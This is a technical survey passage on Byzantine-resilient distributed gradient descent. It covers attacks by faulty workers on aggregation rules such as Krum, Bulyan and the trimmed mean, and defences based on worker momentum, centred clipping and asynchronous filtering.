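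Without an adversary, convergence is usually enough, because most of the minima that gradient descent finds are about equally good. An adversary can make training end in a bad one. Suppose that the loss, as a function of one parameter, has a good minimum at 0, a bad one at 8, and a peak between them at 5. The parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the adversary can add −10 to this parameter's gradient in every round, and the honest gradients are much smaller, the parameter rises by about 1 per round and passes the peak after about six rounds. The adversary can then stop, because the honest gradients carry the parameter the rest of the way to 8. The gradient there is zero, so this outcome is consistent with a theorem that guarantees only convergence to a stationary point.

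### Why distance misses a large error

To add −10 to one coordinate, the adversary has to get a forged vector past the aggregation rule. Krum compares vectors by distance, which combines the differences on all coordinates into one number. Suppose two honest gradients differ by about 0.01 on each of a million coordinates. The squared distance between them is about $10^6 \times 0.01^2 = 100$, so they are about 10 apart. A forged vector that matches one of them on every coordinate except one, where it is wrong by 10, is also 10 away from it. Distance alone therefore can't distinguish the forged vector from an honest one, although its error on that coordinate is about a thousand times the normal difference.

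If honest gradients differ by about $\delta$ in each of $d$ coordinates, they are about $\delta\sqrt d$ apart, and the adversary can put an error of that order on a single coordinate. With 10,000 parameters, the error can be 100 times the normal difference, and with a billion parameters, more than 30,000 times. The possible error therefore grows with the size of the model, even if every honest gradient is as accurate as before.

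The attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues uses this room. In each round, the adversary averages the honest gradients, adds an amount $\gamma$ to one coordinate, and estimates the largest $\gamma$ for which the rule would still select the result. All $f$ Byzantine workers then send that vector. Starting from the average helps because it is closer to each honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another. In the example, it is only about 7 from each of them, a squared distance of 50.

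Sending identical copies helps even more against Krum. Take the smallest number of workers that Krum allows, $n=2f+3$, so that each score adds up $f+1$ squared distances. For a Byzantine vector, all of these are zero except the two distances to honest vectors. For an honest vector, all $f+1$ are about 100. Krum therefore selects the forged vector if

$$2(\gamma^2+50) < 100(f+1), \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma<\sqrt{50f}.$$

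With 27 Byzantine workers out of 57, $\gamma$ can reach about 36. How far the adversary can deviate thus grows with $\sqrt f$ as well as $\sqrt d$. The adversary may not need to see the honest gradients, since it can start from a gradient it computes honestly, which estimates their average.

This is consistent with Krum's theorem, which limits the direction and length of the output but not the error on any one coordinate. With 11 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, the theorem requires the gradient to be at least 8.4 times as long as the noise. The noise in the example is about 7, so the gradient's length must be at least about 60. An error of 10 at right angles to that gradient turns the output by less than 10 degrees, so a small step still lowers the loss.

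Measuring distance differently does not solve the problem. The server could compare two vectors only by their largest difference on any coordinate, which would expose a single large error. But the adversary could then shift *every* coordinate by about as much as honest vectors differ. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this version of the attack against such rules. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) gives another reason to distrust rules that select a whole vector. If faults are scattered so that every vector has one bad coordinate, any rule that outputs a received vector outputs a bad value, even though most workers' values are correct on each coordinate.

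### Bulyan's two stages

The remedy that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose is to compare the values on each coordinate after a rule like Krum has selected the vectors. They call it Bulyan, after a Byzantine general in North Africa who betrayed the empire. It works in two stages:

1. The server applies a base rule, such as Krum, to the received vectors and moves the selected one to a separate set. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until the set contains $n-2f$ of them.
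2. For each coordinate, the server finds the median of the $n-2f$ values in the set and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it.

If the base rule computes a new point, as the geometric median does, the server moves the received vector closest to that point.

Bulyan requires $n\ge 4f+3$. The set then contains at least $2f+3$ vectors, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, so at least $f+3$ are honest. Honest workers therefore have a majority on every coordinate, so the median lies within the range of their values. The second stage averages at least three values.

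Suppose that $n=7$, $f=1$, and the forged vector is among the five selected. On the attacked coordinate, the five values are 0.98, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 11. Their median is 1.01, and Bulyan averages the three values closest to it, which gives 1.01, while Krum alone could have output 11.

The requirement $n\ge4f+3$ is also meant to give Krum enough vectors to choose from, since Krum needs at least $2f+3$. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that it ensures this for every repetition, but the last repetition has only $2f+1$ vectors left. Later versions of Bulyan, such as the one in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), stop two selections earlier, so Krum always has enough vectors. With $n=4f+3$, these versions then keep only one value per coordinate.

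### What the bound on each coordinate covers

El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest worker's value, on any coordinate, is of order $s/\sqrt d$, where $s$ is the noise in an honest gradient. In the example with a million coordinates, $s$ is about 7, so the difference is of order 0.007. With Krum, the difference could be 10 or more.

The second stage leaves out $2f$ values. If a Byzantine value enters the average, at most $f-1$ of the values left out are Byzantine, so at least $f+1$ are honest. These honest values are at least as far from the median as the Byzantine one. Because the median lies among honest values, their spread limits how far any averaged value can be from the median.

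The published proof includes the stronger claim that every averaged value lies between two honest values, which is not always true. Suppose that the honest values are −10, −9, 0 and 1 and the Byzantine value is 5. The median is 0, and the three values closest to it are 0, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, which is higher than any honest value. The bound still holds, but with a larger constant.

A more serious weakness is that the proof goes from whole vectors to single coordinates by dividing the noise by $\sqrt d$, which is valid only if the noise is spread evenly across coordinates. If most of the noise falls on a hundred parameters out of a million, honest values for those parameters differ by much more than $s/\sqrt d$, and the error in Bulyan's output can also be much larger than that.

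The bound shrinks as the model grows only if the total noise $s$ stays the same. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) criticises this as a stronger assumption than other papers make. Krum's analysis lets the distance between honest gradients grow like $\sqrt d$, and under that assumption Bulyan's total error is of the same order as Krum's. This is because small errors on many coordinates can add up to a large total error. An error of 0.01 on each of a million coordinates amounts to a distance of 10, the same as an error of 10 on one coordinate. Bulyan stops the adversary from concentrating the error on one parameter but not from spreading it over all of them, which is how the attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) later defeated Bulyan.

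Defences other than Krum and Bulyan can also suffer bias that grows with $\sqrt d$. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attack whose total bias grew like $\sqrt d$ against two of the strongest defences from high-dimensional statistics, although idealised analysis of those defences suggested it would not.

*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) uses the bound to define a stronger form of Byzantine resilience. A rule is *weakly* Byzantine-resilient if training converges to a stationary point despite $f$ Byzantine workers. It is *strongly* resilient if, in addition, every coordinate of its output is within order $1/\sqrt d$ of some honest worker's value for that coordinate, on average over the random samples.

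The stronger definition is meant to keep training out of bad local minima, but it applies only to a single round. In the earlier example, an adversary limited to 0.01 per round moves the parameter by only 0.001 per round. Crossing the ridge would then take 5,000 rounds rather than about six, even if honest gradients did not counteract the attack. The attack is therefore much harder, but meeting the definition does not prove that the final model is good.

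### Attacks on digits and photographs

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, with a network of about 80,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a network of about a million. The CIFAR-10 test is close to what a referee had requested for Krum. They compared Krum with two other rules. The medoid is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others, and it takes less computation than the geometric median, for which it is a substitute. Subset search, which they call Brute, averages the $n-f$ vectors that lie closest together. The baseline was the average of the honest gradients alone.

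| Data | Honest + Byzantine workers | Initial learning rate | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 + 27 (subset search: 6 + 5) | 1 | Krum and medoid: ineffective models. Subset search: resists |
| CIFAR-10 | 21 + 18 (subset search: 6 + 5) | 0.1 | Krum: accuracy down 33%. Medoid: no useful model. Subset search: resists |
| CIFAR-10 | 21 + 18 (subset search: 6 + 5) | 0.5 | All three fail |
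| MNIST | 30 + 9 | 1 | Krum and medoid fail. Bulyan: same accuracy as the honest average |
| MNIST | 30 + 9 | 0.2 | Krum and medoid learn, but very slowly. Bulyan: unaffected |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 + 9 | 0.25 | Only Bulyan is unaffected |

In the first test the adversary attacked only during the first 50 rounds, but with Krum and the medoid the model was still ineffective 950 rounds later. This is the best evidence that a short attack can leave a model in a region from which ordinary training does not escape. However, the experiments measured accuracy, not the length of the gradient, so they do not show directly that the model had reached a stationary point.

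The learning rate multiplies the forged error, so an error of 10 moves the parameter by 10 at a rate of 1 but by 2 at a rate of 0.2. A low rate protected Krum on MNIST, but training became so slow that El Mhamdi and colleagues did not consider this a solution. Smaller batches also help the adversary because they make honest gradients noisier, which lets a forged vector lie farther from them and still look normal.

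The good results for subset search are hard to compare with the others. It was tested with only 11 workers, each using 256 images per gradient, compared with 83 or 128 for Krum. Its proof also allows more noise, up to about 94% of the gradient's length for 11 workers with 3 Byzantine, while Krum's theorem allows 12%. Even so, subset search failed on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate. It also failed on MNIST when it measured distance by the largest coordinate difference and the adversary shifted every coordinate.

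The comparison between Krum and Bulyan is fairer because both faced 9 Byzantine workers out of 39. Krum also failed with that number at a learning rate of 1, so fewer adversaries alone do not explain Bulyan's success.

### What the protection costs

With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, subset search has to examine about $1.4\times10^{16}$ subsets. A server that examined a billion per second would need more than five months for one round of training. Bulyan with Krum takes about as much computation as Krum alone, of order $n^2d$, because the server can compute the distances once and reuse them in every repetition.

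Bulyan also discards information. With 39 workers and $f=9$, it averages only 3 of the 39 values on each coordinate, so much more noise remains than if it averaged them all. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the effect without attackers by comparing Bulyan's accuracy with that of averaging after 250 rounds on MNIST and 350 on CIFAR-10. Bulyan learned more slowly when each worker used only a few images per gradient, but the difference became small at 24 images for MNIST and 36 for CIFAR-10, which are ordinary batch sizes. However, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* states that Bulyan's proof also relies on Krum's noise condition. For 39 workers and $f=9$, the noise must stay below about 5.5% of the gradient's length, which may require a larger batch than fast learning does.

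Multi-Bulyan reduces the waste by using MultiKrum in the first stage. In each repetition, the server records the vector that Krum selects and the average that MultiKrum computes. For each coordinate, it then takes the median of the selected vectors and averages the recorded MultiKrum values closest to that median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with no attackers, multi-Bulyan progresses at $(n-2f-2)/n$ of the speed of averaging, which is 49% for 39 workers and $f=9$, and over 99% for 1,000 workers and $f=1$. Their abstract gives a higher ratio, $(n-f)/n$, which would be 77% in the first case, but the theorem does not support it.

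El-Mhamdi and colleagues also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 11 workers and no attack. Multi-Bulyan was almost as accurate as averaging, while the median did noticeably worse. They emphasise that multi-Bulyan's computation grows only in proportion to $d$, but it also grows with the square of the number of workers. On a graphics card, it ran faster than a standard implementation of the median with up to 9 workers when the model had 100,000 parameters, and with up to 15 when it had ten million.

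*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) measured how much MultiKrum and Bulyan slow training in a full system built on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The system ran on 20 machines, one server and 19 workers, with $f=4$, the most that Bulyan allows with 19 workers. Without any attack, ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy on CIFAR-10. MultiKrum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. Aggregation took up 27% of the running time with MultiKrum and 52% with Bulyan.

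These overheads come from computation alone, because the batches were large enough that noise did not slow training. With a larger network, the workers spend more time computing gradients, so aggregation takes up a smaller share of the total time.

The aggregation rule alone did not secure the system, because TensorFlow allowed any machine in the cluster to run code on any other. A Byzantine worker could have overwritten the model's parameters without sending a gradient, so Damaskinos and colleagues had to patch TensorFlow. Because their system tolerated bad vectors, it could also use a faster network protocol that does not resend lost data. When the network dropped 10% of packets, the system reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow with its usual protocol.

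Damaskinos and colleagues suggest that MultiKrum may be enough against an attacker with no more computing power than the server. They estimate that finding the most harmful vector MultiKrum would accept takes about $nd/\epsilon$ operations for a precision of $\epsilon$. With 100 workers, a billion parameters and a precision of $10^{-9}$, that is $10^{20}$ operations per round. But an attacker hardly needs such precision, since an error slightly below the maximum does nearly as much harm. At a precision of 0.1, the same formula gives $10^{12}$ operations, so the computation required for the attack is a weak reason to do without Bulyan.

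### A quarter instead of a half

Bulyan tolerates about half as many Byzantine workers as Krum:

| Workers | Most that Krum tolerates | Most that Bulyan tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 39 | 18 | 9 |
| 100 | 48 | 24 |

To tolerate 10 Byzantine workers, Krum needs 23 workers in total and Bulyan needs 43. The larger requirement hardly matters in a data centre, where few machines fail at once. It matters more in small groups, which may be unable to meet it, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out. It also matters in federated learning if an attacker can register many false participants.

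Much of the tolerance that Bulyan gives up was of little use, because even the best possible rule allows a large error when nearly half the workers are Byzantine. With 39 workers, the lowest robustness coefficient that any rule can have is 0.43 for 9 Byzantine workers but 6 for 18. In return for the lower tolerance, Bulyan limits the error on each parameter, which Krum does not do for any proportion of Byzantine workers.

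It may be possible to get that limit with fewer workers. Damaskinos and colleagues count Draco, a system in which several workers compute the same gradients, as strongly resilient with only $2f+1$ workers. However, its workers must share their data, which rules out most federated learning, and in their tests it processed batches at least ten times more slowly than the other systems. If the aim is only to limit the total error, the proportion of Byzantine workers can also exceed a quarter. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) shows that the geometric median tolerates any proportion below one half, with an error constant that does not grow with $d$, when the server first averages the vectors in small random groups.

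The trimmed mean is the least favorable comparison for Bulyan. It keeps every coordinate within the range of honest values and needs only $n>2f$. With 39 workers and $f=9$, it averages 21 values per coordinate, while Bulyan averages 3. Bulyan's advantage is that its first stage can remove forged vectors that look suspicious as a whole before the server compares single coordinates. However, El Mhamdi and colleagues did not test the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median. Their experiments therefore show that protecting each coordinate works, but not that the first stage is worth the extra workers.

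## Small deviations repeated over many rounds, and momentum as the defence

Bulyan and the trimmed mean keep each coordinate of the combined gradient close to the honest values. But those values differ from one another, and an adversary can send false values that fall within their range. In *A Little Is Enough*, Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg had the Byzantine workers shift every coordinate by about one standard deviation of the honest values, the same way in every round. No forged value looks unusual, since about a third of the honest values lie farther from the average if they follow a normal distribution.

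The shift does harm because it repeats. Over $T$ rounds, random errors partly cancel and add up to only about $\sqrt T$ times the error of one round, while a constant shift adds up to $T$ times itself. Suppose the combined gradient has random noise of size 1 and a shift of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the two have moved the model about equally far, but after 10,000, the shift has moved it ten times as far as the noise. As the model gets worse, the honest gradients oppose the shift, so the model usually settles where the two cancel, which may be far from a good model.

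### Hiding inside the honest spread

To control the median of $n$ values, the $f$ Byzantine workers need a majority, so they are short of

$$s=\Big\lfloor \frac n2+1\Big\rfloor-f$$

workers. They do not have to recruit anyone. It is enough that $s$ honest workers happen to send values even farther out than the forged one, since the forged value is then the median. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The attack uses the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z)<(n-s)/n$, and every Byzantine worker sends $\mu_j+z\sigma_j$ on coordinate $j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of the honest values. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, $s=2$ and $z$ is 1.75.

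The adversary can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from correct gradients on its own workers' data, so it does not need to see the honest workers' gradients.

Suppose that eight honest workers send −1.4, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, which average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.87. Three Byzantine workers all send 0.8. The outputs are:

| Average | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
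| 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The plain average does best because it keeps the low honest values that balance the shift. The trimmed mean drops the three lowest values, which are all honest, but only one forged value.

Krum remains vulnerable when the model has many parameters, for the same reason as in the single-coordinate attack. A vector shifted by one standard deviation on every coordinate is still no farther from the honest vectors than the honest vectors are from one another, and the attackers' identical copies of it give it the lowest score.

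### Accuracy lost under the attack

Baruch and colleagues first measured how a shift affects accuracy by applying it to all 51 workers, with no defence. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 59.6% accuracy without a shift, 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and 20.9% with a full one. On MNIST, a shift of a full standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4%. MNIST is an easier task and workers agree more on it, so a standard deviation is a smaller distance.

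They then gave the adversary 20% of the workers on CIFAR-10, about 10 of the 51, and a shift of one standard deviation:

| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The drops must be relative to the baseline, since a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. The last column is based on that reading. With only 5% of the workers Byzantine, Krum's accuracy still fell by 33%.

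For 10 Byzantine workers out of 51, the formula gives a $z$ of about 0.5, so the shift in this test was twice the shift that would control the median. The attack still worked on the trimmed mean because that version averages the $n-2f$ values closest to the median, as Bulyan's second stage does, and a forged value can be among them without being the median.

Bulyan did worse against this attack than this trimmed mean alone, because its extra selection stage can raise the Byzantine share. That stage removes $2f$ vectors, and all of them may be honest. On MNIST, the 12 Byzantine workers could supply 12 of the 27 vectors that reached the second stage.

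Averaging is still no defence, because the adversary can assign one worker to send an enormous vector in case the server averages. The network was also small and its baseline low, so the exact losses may not carry over to better models. (With smaller shifts, the same method can plant a backdoor.)

### Why a server without memory cannot win

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no filter is enough if the server ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same when the workers' names are reshuffled separately in each round, including Krum, Bulyan, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

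The proof constructs two tasks that such a server cannot distinguish. In one example, there are 200 workers, at most 48 of them Byzantine, and the model has one parameter $x$.

- In the noisy task, all workers are honest. Each gradient is $x-5$ with a probability of 4% and $x$ otherwise. The average gradient is $x-0.2$, so the best model is $x=0.2$.
- In the attacked task, every honest gradient is exactly $x$, so the best model is $x=0$. But in each round about eight Byzantine workers send $x-5$, with the exact number drawn at random to match the noisy task.

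The server receives about 192 copies of $x$ and eight of $x-5$ in both tasks. It should use the eight in the noisy task, where they carry real information about the data, and ignore them in the attacked task. A server that cannot distinguish the tasks must miss the best model by at least 0.1 in one of them, however many rounds it runs.

In general, let the loss be bowl-shaped with curvature at least $\mu$, let the honest noise have variance $\sigma^2$, and let a fraction $\delta$ of the workers be Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues show that, with enough workers, some task leaves any memoryless method with an excess loss of at least order

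$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

The error grows as the loss function gets flatter. With a tenth of the curvature, the best models in the two tasks above would be 2 apart instead of 0.2.

A server that records what each worker sends can easily tell the two tasks apart. Over 100 rounds of the noisy task, each worker sends the odd value about four times. In the attacked task, 152 workers never send it, and the Byzantine workers send it about 17 times each if they take turns.

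This defence works only if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If the adversary could control a different group in every round, records of past rounds would be useless, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound would apply to all algorithms. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under a new name.

### What momentum at the workers does

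Momentum is a low-overhead form of memory that many training programs already use. The server usually applies it to the combined gradient. The theorem still covers this case, because the server stores its own past outputs but not what each worker sent. *A Little Is Enough* reports a momentum of 0.9 in its experiments but does not specify whether the server or the workers applied it.

The alternative is for each honest worker to average its own gradients over time and send the result:

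$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t,\qquad m_0=0.$$

The parameter $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the worker forgets. Substituting the formula into itself gives

$$m_t=(1-\beta)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\beta^k g_{t-k}.$$

If the noise in each gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and is uncorrelated between rounds, the variances add up with squared weights. After many rounds, the noise in $m_t$ has variance

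$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^{2k}=\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}\,\sigma^2=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

A constant shift does not shrink in this way, because the weights themselves add up to 1. The table gives the effect for two common values:

| $\beta$ | Variance left | Standard deviation left | Average age of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 100% | 0 rounds |
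| 0.9 | 1/19 | 23% | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | 1/199 | 7% | 99 rounds |

Without momentum, a forged shift of one standard deviation was easy to hide. With momentum, the honest vectors are less spread out, so the same shift lies 4.4 standard deviations from their average when $\beta=0.9$ and 14 when $\beta=0.99$. A careful adversary can still stay hidden by reducing its shift to fit the narrower spread, but it then does less damage per round.

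Matching $\beta=0.99$ with larger batches would take 199 times as many examples per gradient. Momentum instead reuses old gradients, which workers computed at earlier parameters. If the model moves quickly, a gradient from 99 rounds ago may point the wrong way, so strong momentum requires a small learning rate.

### Tests of worker momentum

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault examined this defence in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient SGD* (2021). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first paper to discuss the value of worker momentum for Byzantine resilience. The 2021 paper's many experiments showed that momentum helped some aggregation rules against the small constant shift and against inner-product manipulation, in which Byzantine workers send a multiple of the honest average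 with its sign reversed. The paper gave no convergence guarantee.

Karimireddy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine in most tests and 11 under inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried.

The best results in almost all of these tests came from centred clipping, a rule they designed. The server starts from a guess $v$, normally its output from the previous round, and computes

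$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\Big).$$

The server counts vectors within a distance $\tau$ of the guess in full. For every other vector, it shortens the difference from the guess to length $\tau$. One worker can therefore move the result by at most $\tau/n$ in a step. The computation grows in proportion to $n$, compared with $n^2$ for Krum.

Centred clipping also addresses a failure that can occur without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before, and computed each gradient on one image. The two most common classes made up 75% of the data. Rules based on the median or the geometric median treated the gradients from rare classes as outliers, and accuracy levelled off at 75%. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

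Farhadkhani and colleagues tested momentum more widely, in over 1,500 configurations with five runs each, covering six values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.999, four attacks and eight aggregation rules. Six of the rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, came close to the accuracy of training without an attack when $\beta$ was 0.99. This held with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 on CIFAR-10 and 5 out of 15 on MNIST. Without momentum, the small constant shift could still ruin training with the same rules.

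Momentum did not help every rule. Comparative gradient elimination, which filters vectors by their length, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with $\beta=0$ and $\beta=0.99$. Centred clipping resisted the small constant shift much better at $\beta=0.99$ than without momentum, but it did far worse against workers that trained on wrong labels. It could perform well at $\beta=0.9$. One possible cause of this inconsistency is the threshold $\tau$, which should shrink as momentum reduces the spread of the honest workers' vectors, so a value that suits one $\beta$ may be wrong for another.

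### The convergence theorem

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with worker momentum converges, but their proof for centred clipping holds only when at most about 10% of workers are Byzantine, and its error bound has a constant of 4,000. They did not try to optimise either number. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that setting the clipping threshold requires knowing the noise variance in advance.

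Their own theorem covers any rule that stays close enough to the honest average. A rule $F$ is $(f,\lambda)$-*resilient averaging* if, for all inputs and every set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert\le\lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert .$$

This resembles the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, but it compares the error with the largest distance between two honest vectors instead of their variance. No rule can have a $\lambda$ below $f/(n-f)$. For a large model with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the proved values are:

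| Rule | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.25 |
| Subset search (smallest diameter) | 0.50 |
| Geometric median | 2.03 |
| Krum (a variant) | 2.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.24 |
| Median | 5.59 |

The theorem makes two assumptions about the honest workers' task. The gradient must change by at most $L$ times the distance that the parameters move, and honest gradients must be correct on average, with noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$. The server fixes the number of rounds $T$ in advance, uses a constant learning rate $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, and sets

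$$\beta=\sqrt{1-24\gamma L}.$$

At the end, it outputs the parameters $\hat\theta$ from a randomly chosen round. If $T$ is large enough, the expected squared length of the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{n-f}+\lambda^2(n-f)\Big)}.$$

This bound tends to zero as $T$ grows, for any $f<n/2$. Krum's original theorem could not guarantee this, because of its noise condition. With momentum, the noise in the vectors that reach the server shrinks with longer training, because a larger $T$ means a smaller $\gamma$ and a $\beta$ closer to 1. However, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

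The formula for $\beta$ balances two errors. One is the distance between honest workers' momentum vectors, which makes an adversary's deviations harder to detect. The other is the gap between the average of those vectors and the current gradient, which arises because momentum includes old gradients. A larger $\beta$ reduces the distance but widens the gap. Tracking only the loss from round to round, as in the usual proof, is not enough here, so Farhadkhani and colleagues track the loss plus a multiple of the squared gap.

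For Krum and the two medians, the term $\lambda^2(n-f)$ grows with the number of workers, so the bound gets worse as more honest workers join. This comes at least partly from measuring the spread among honest workers by its largest distance. Later bounds that use $\kappa$, and therefore the variance, do not have the factor $n-f$.

### Double momentum and compressed messages

Sending a vector of $d$ numbers every round uses a lot of bandwidth when the model is large. Workers can compress the vector, for example by sending only the largest tenth of its entries, but compression makes honest messages differ more from one another, which an adversary can exploit. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum and Variance Reduction* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called Byz-DM21.

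Each worker applies momentum twice. With $\eta=1-\beta$, it computes

$$v_t=(1-\eta)v_{t-1}+\eta g_t,\qquad u_t=(1-\eta)u_{t-1}+\eta v_t.$$

The server stores an estimate of each worker's $u_t$. Each worker sends only a compressed correction to its estimate. Whatever the compression leaves out remains in the difference between $u_t$ and the estimate, so later corrections can include it. The server then applies a robust rule to the stored estimates.

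Li and colleagues calculate that double momentum leaves noise of variance

$$\eta\,\frac{2-2\eta+\eta^2}{(2-\eta)^3}\,\sigma^2.$$

For $\beta=0.9$ this is 2.6% of the original variance, half of the 5.3% that single momentum leaves. But the average age of the gradients doubles, from 9 rounds to 18. Single momentum with $\beta\approx0.95$ leaves the same noise at almost the same average age, so this calculation alone is not a reason to apply momentum twice. The stronger argument is that one of the terms in the error bound that compression makes worse is proportional to $\eta^4$ for the new method and to $\eta^2$ for its single-momentum predecessor, so it becomes negligible sooner as $\eta$ shrinks.

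A second version, Byz-VR-DM21, adds variance reduction. The worker computes the gradient of the same sample at the new and previous parameters, and uses the difference to update its old average. This requires a second gradient computation per round but removes much of the error from old gradients. To halve the length of the final gradient, Byz-DM21 needs about 16 times as many rounds, while Byz-VR-DM21 needs about 8 times as many. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved the faster rate for uncompressed messages.

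In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, all three methods compressed their messages to a tenth of the entries and used $\beta=0.9$. The table shows the highest test accuracy when the server first averaged each vector with its nearest neighbours and then took the geometric median:

| Attack | Single momentum | Double momentum | Double momentum and variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
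| Small constant shift | 64.1% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 64.9% | 64.3% | 66.2% |
| Wrong labels | 72.8% | 66.0% | 73.3% |
| Reversed signs | 80.1% | 78.4% | 81.2% |
| None | 80.9% | 80.1% | 82.3% |

Double momentum alone did worse than single momentum in every row, and the gains appeared when variance reduction was added. Even with variance reduction, the small constant shift lowered accuracy by almost 14 points compared with training without an attack. Double momentum did help when the honest workers held different mixtures of classes, reaching 55.8% under the small constant shift, compared with 20.2% for single momentum.

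### Assumptions that remain

These theorems still require a trusted server, rounds in which every honest worker takes part, and an honest majority. They guarantee only a nearly flat point, which, as Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, may be a saddle rather than a local minimum. The learning rate and $\beta$ in their theorem depend on $L$ and $\sigma$, which nobody knows exactly for a neural network, so engineers choose both by trial. Variance reduction requires more smoothness, because the gradient on each example must change gradually, not just the average gradient.

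Momentum also helps only when workers take part in more than one round. A phone that joins for a single round has no earlier gradients to average, so its message is as noisy as it would be without momentum.

Momentum also does not remove differences between honest workers that come from their data. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, their gradients differ in the same direction round after round, and averaging over time preserves that difference just as it preserves a Byzantine shift. The bound of Li and colleagues therefore includes a term of order $\kappa\zeta^2$ that more rounds do not reduce, where $\zeta^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the honest average.

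## Training without a trusted server or a common clock

Every guarantee so far assumes an honest server and synchronous rounds. Rouault (2022), in *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, writes that earlier work had always relied on a trusted central server. A Byzantine server defeats every aggregation rule, because it can ignore the rule and set the parameters to anything. In synchronous rounds, the server also has to wait for the slowest honest worker, and if messages can take arbitrarily long, it cannot distinguish a late vector from one that will never arrive.

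### Kardam and gradients that arrive one at a time

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any gradient arrives. A worker may start from the model after update 100 and deliver its gradient after update 112, so the gradient is 12 updates out of date, or stale. Krum and the median do not fit this setting because the server receives one gradient at a time instead of $n$, and workers computed the earlier gradients at different parameters.

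Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) presented Kardam in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* and describe it as the first asynchronous method that tolerates Byzantine workers. The server tests each gradient with two filters and then weights it by its age.

The first filter measures how fast gradients change as the model moves. Each worker $p$ has a rate of change based on its last two gradients and the parameters at which it computed them:

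$$r_p=\frac{\lVert g_p-g_p^{\text{prev}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_p-\theta_p^{\text{prev}}\rVert}.$$

When a new gradient arrives, the server divides the gradient's distance from the last one it applied by the length of the model's last step. It accepts the gradient only if this ratio is no higher than the $(n-f)$-th smallest $r_p$, which is the seventh smallest for 10 workers and $f=3$. The test assumes a smooth loss, whose gradient cannot change much over a short step. If the loss is $\theta^2$ and the last step moved $\theta$ from 5 to 4.9, the true gradient changes from 10 to 9.8, a ratio of 2. A Byzantine worker that sends −98 produces a ratio of 1,080.

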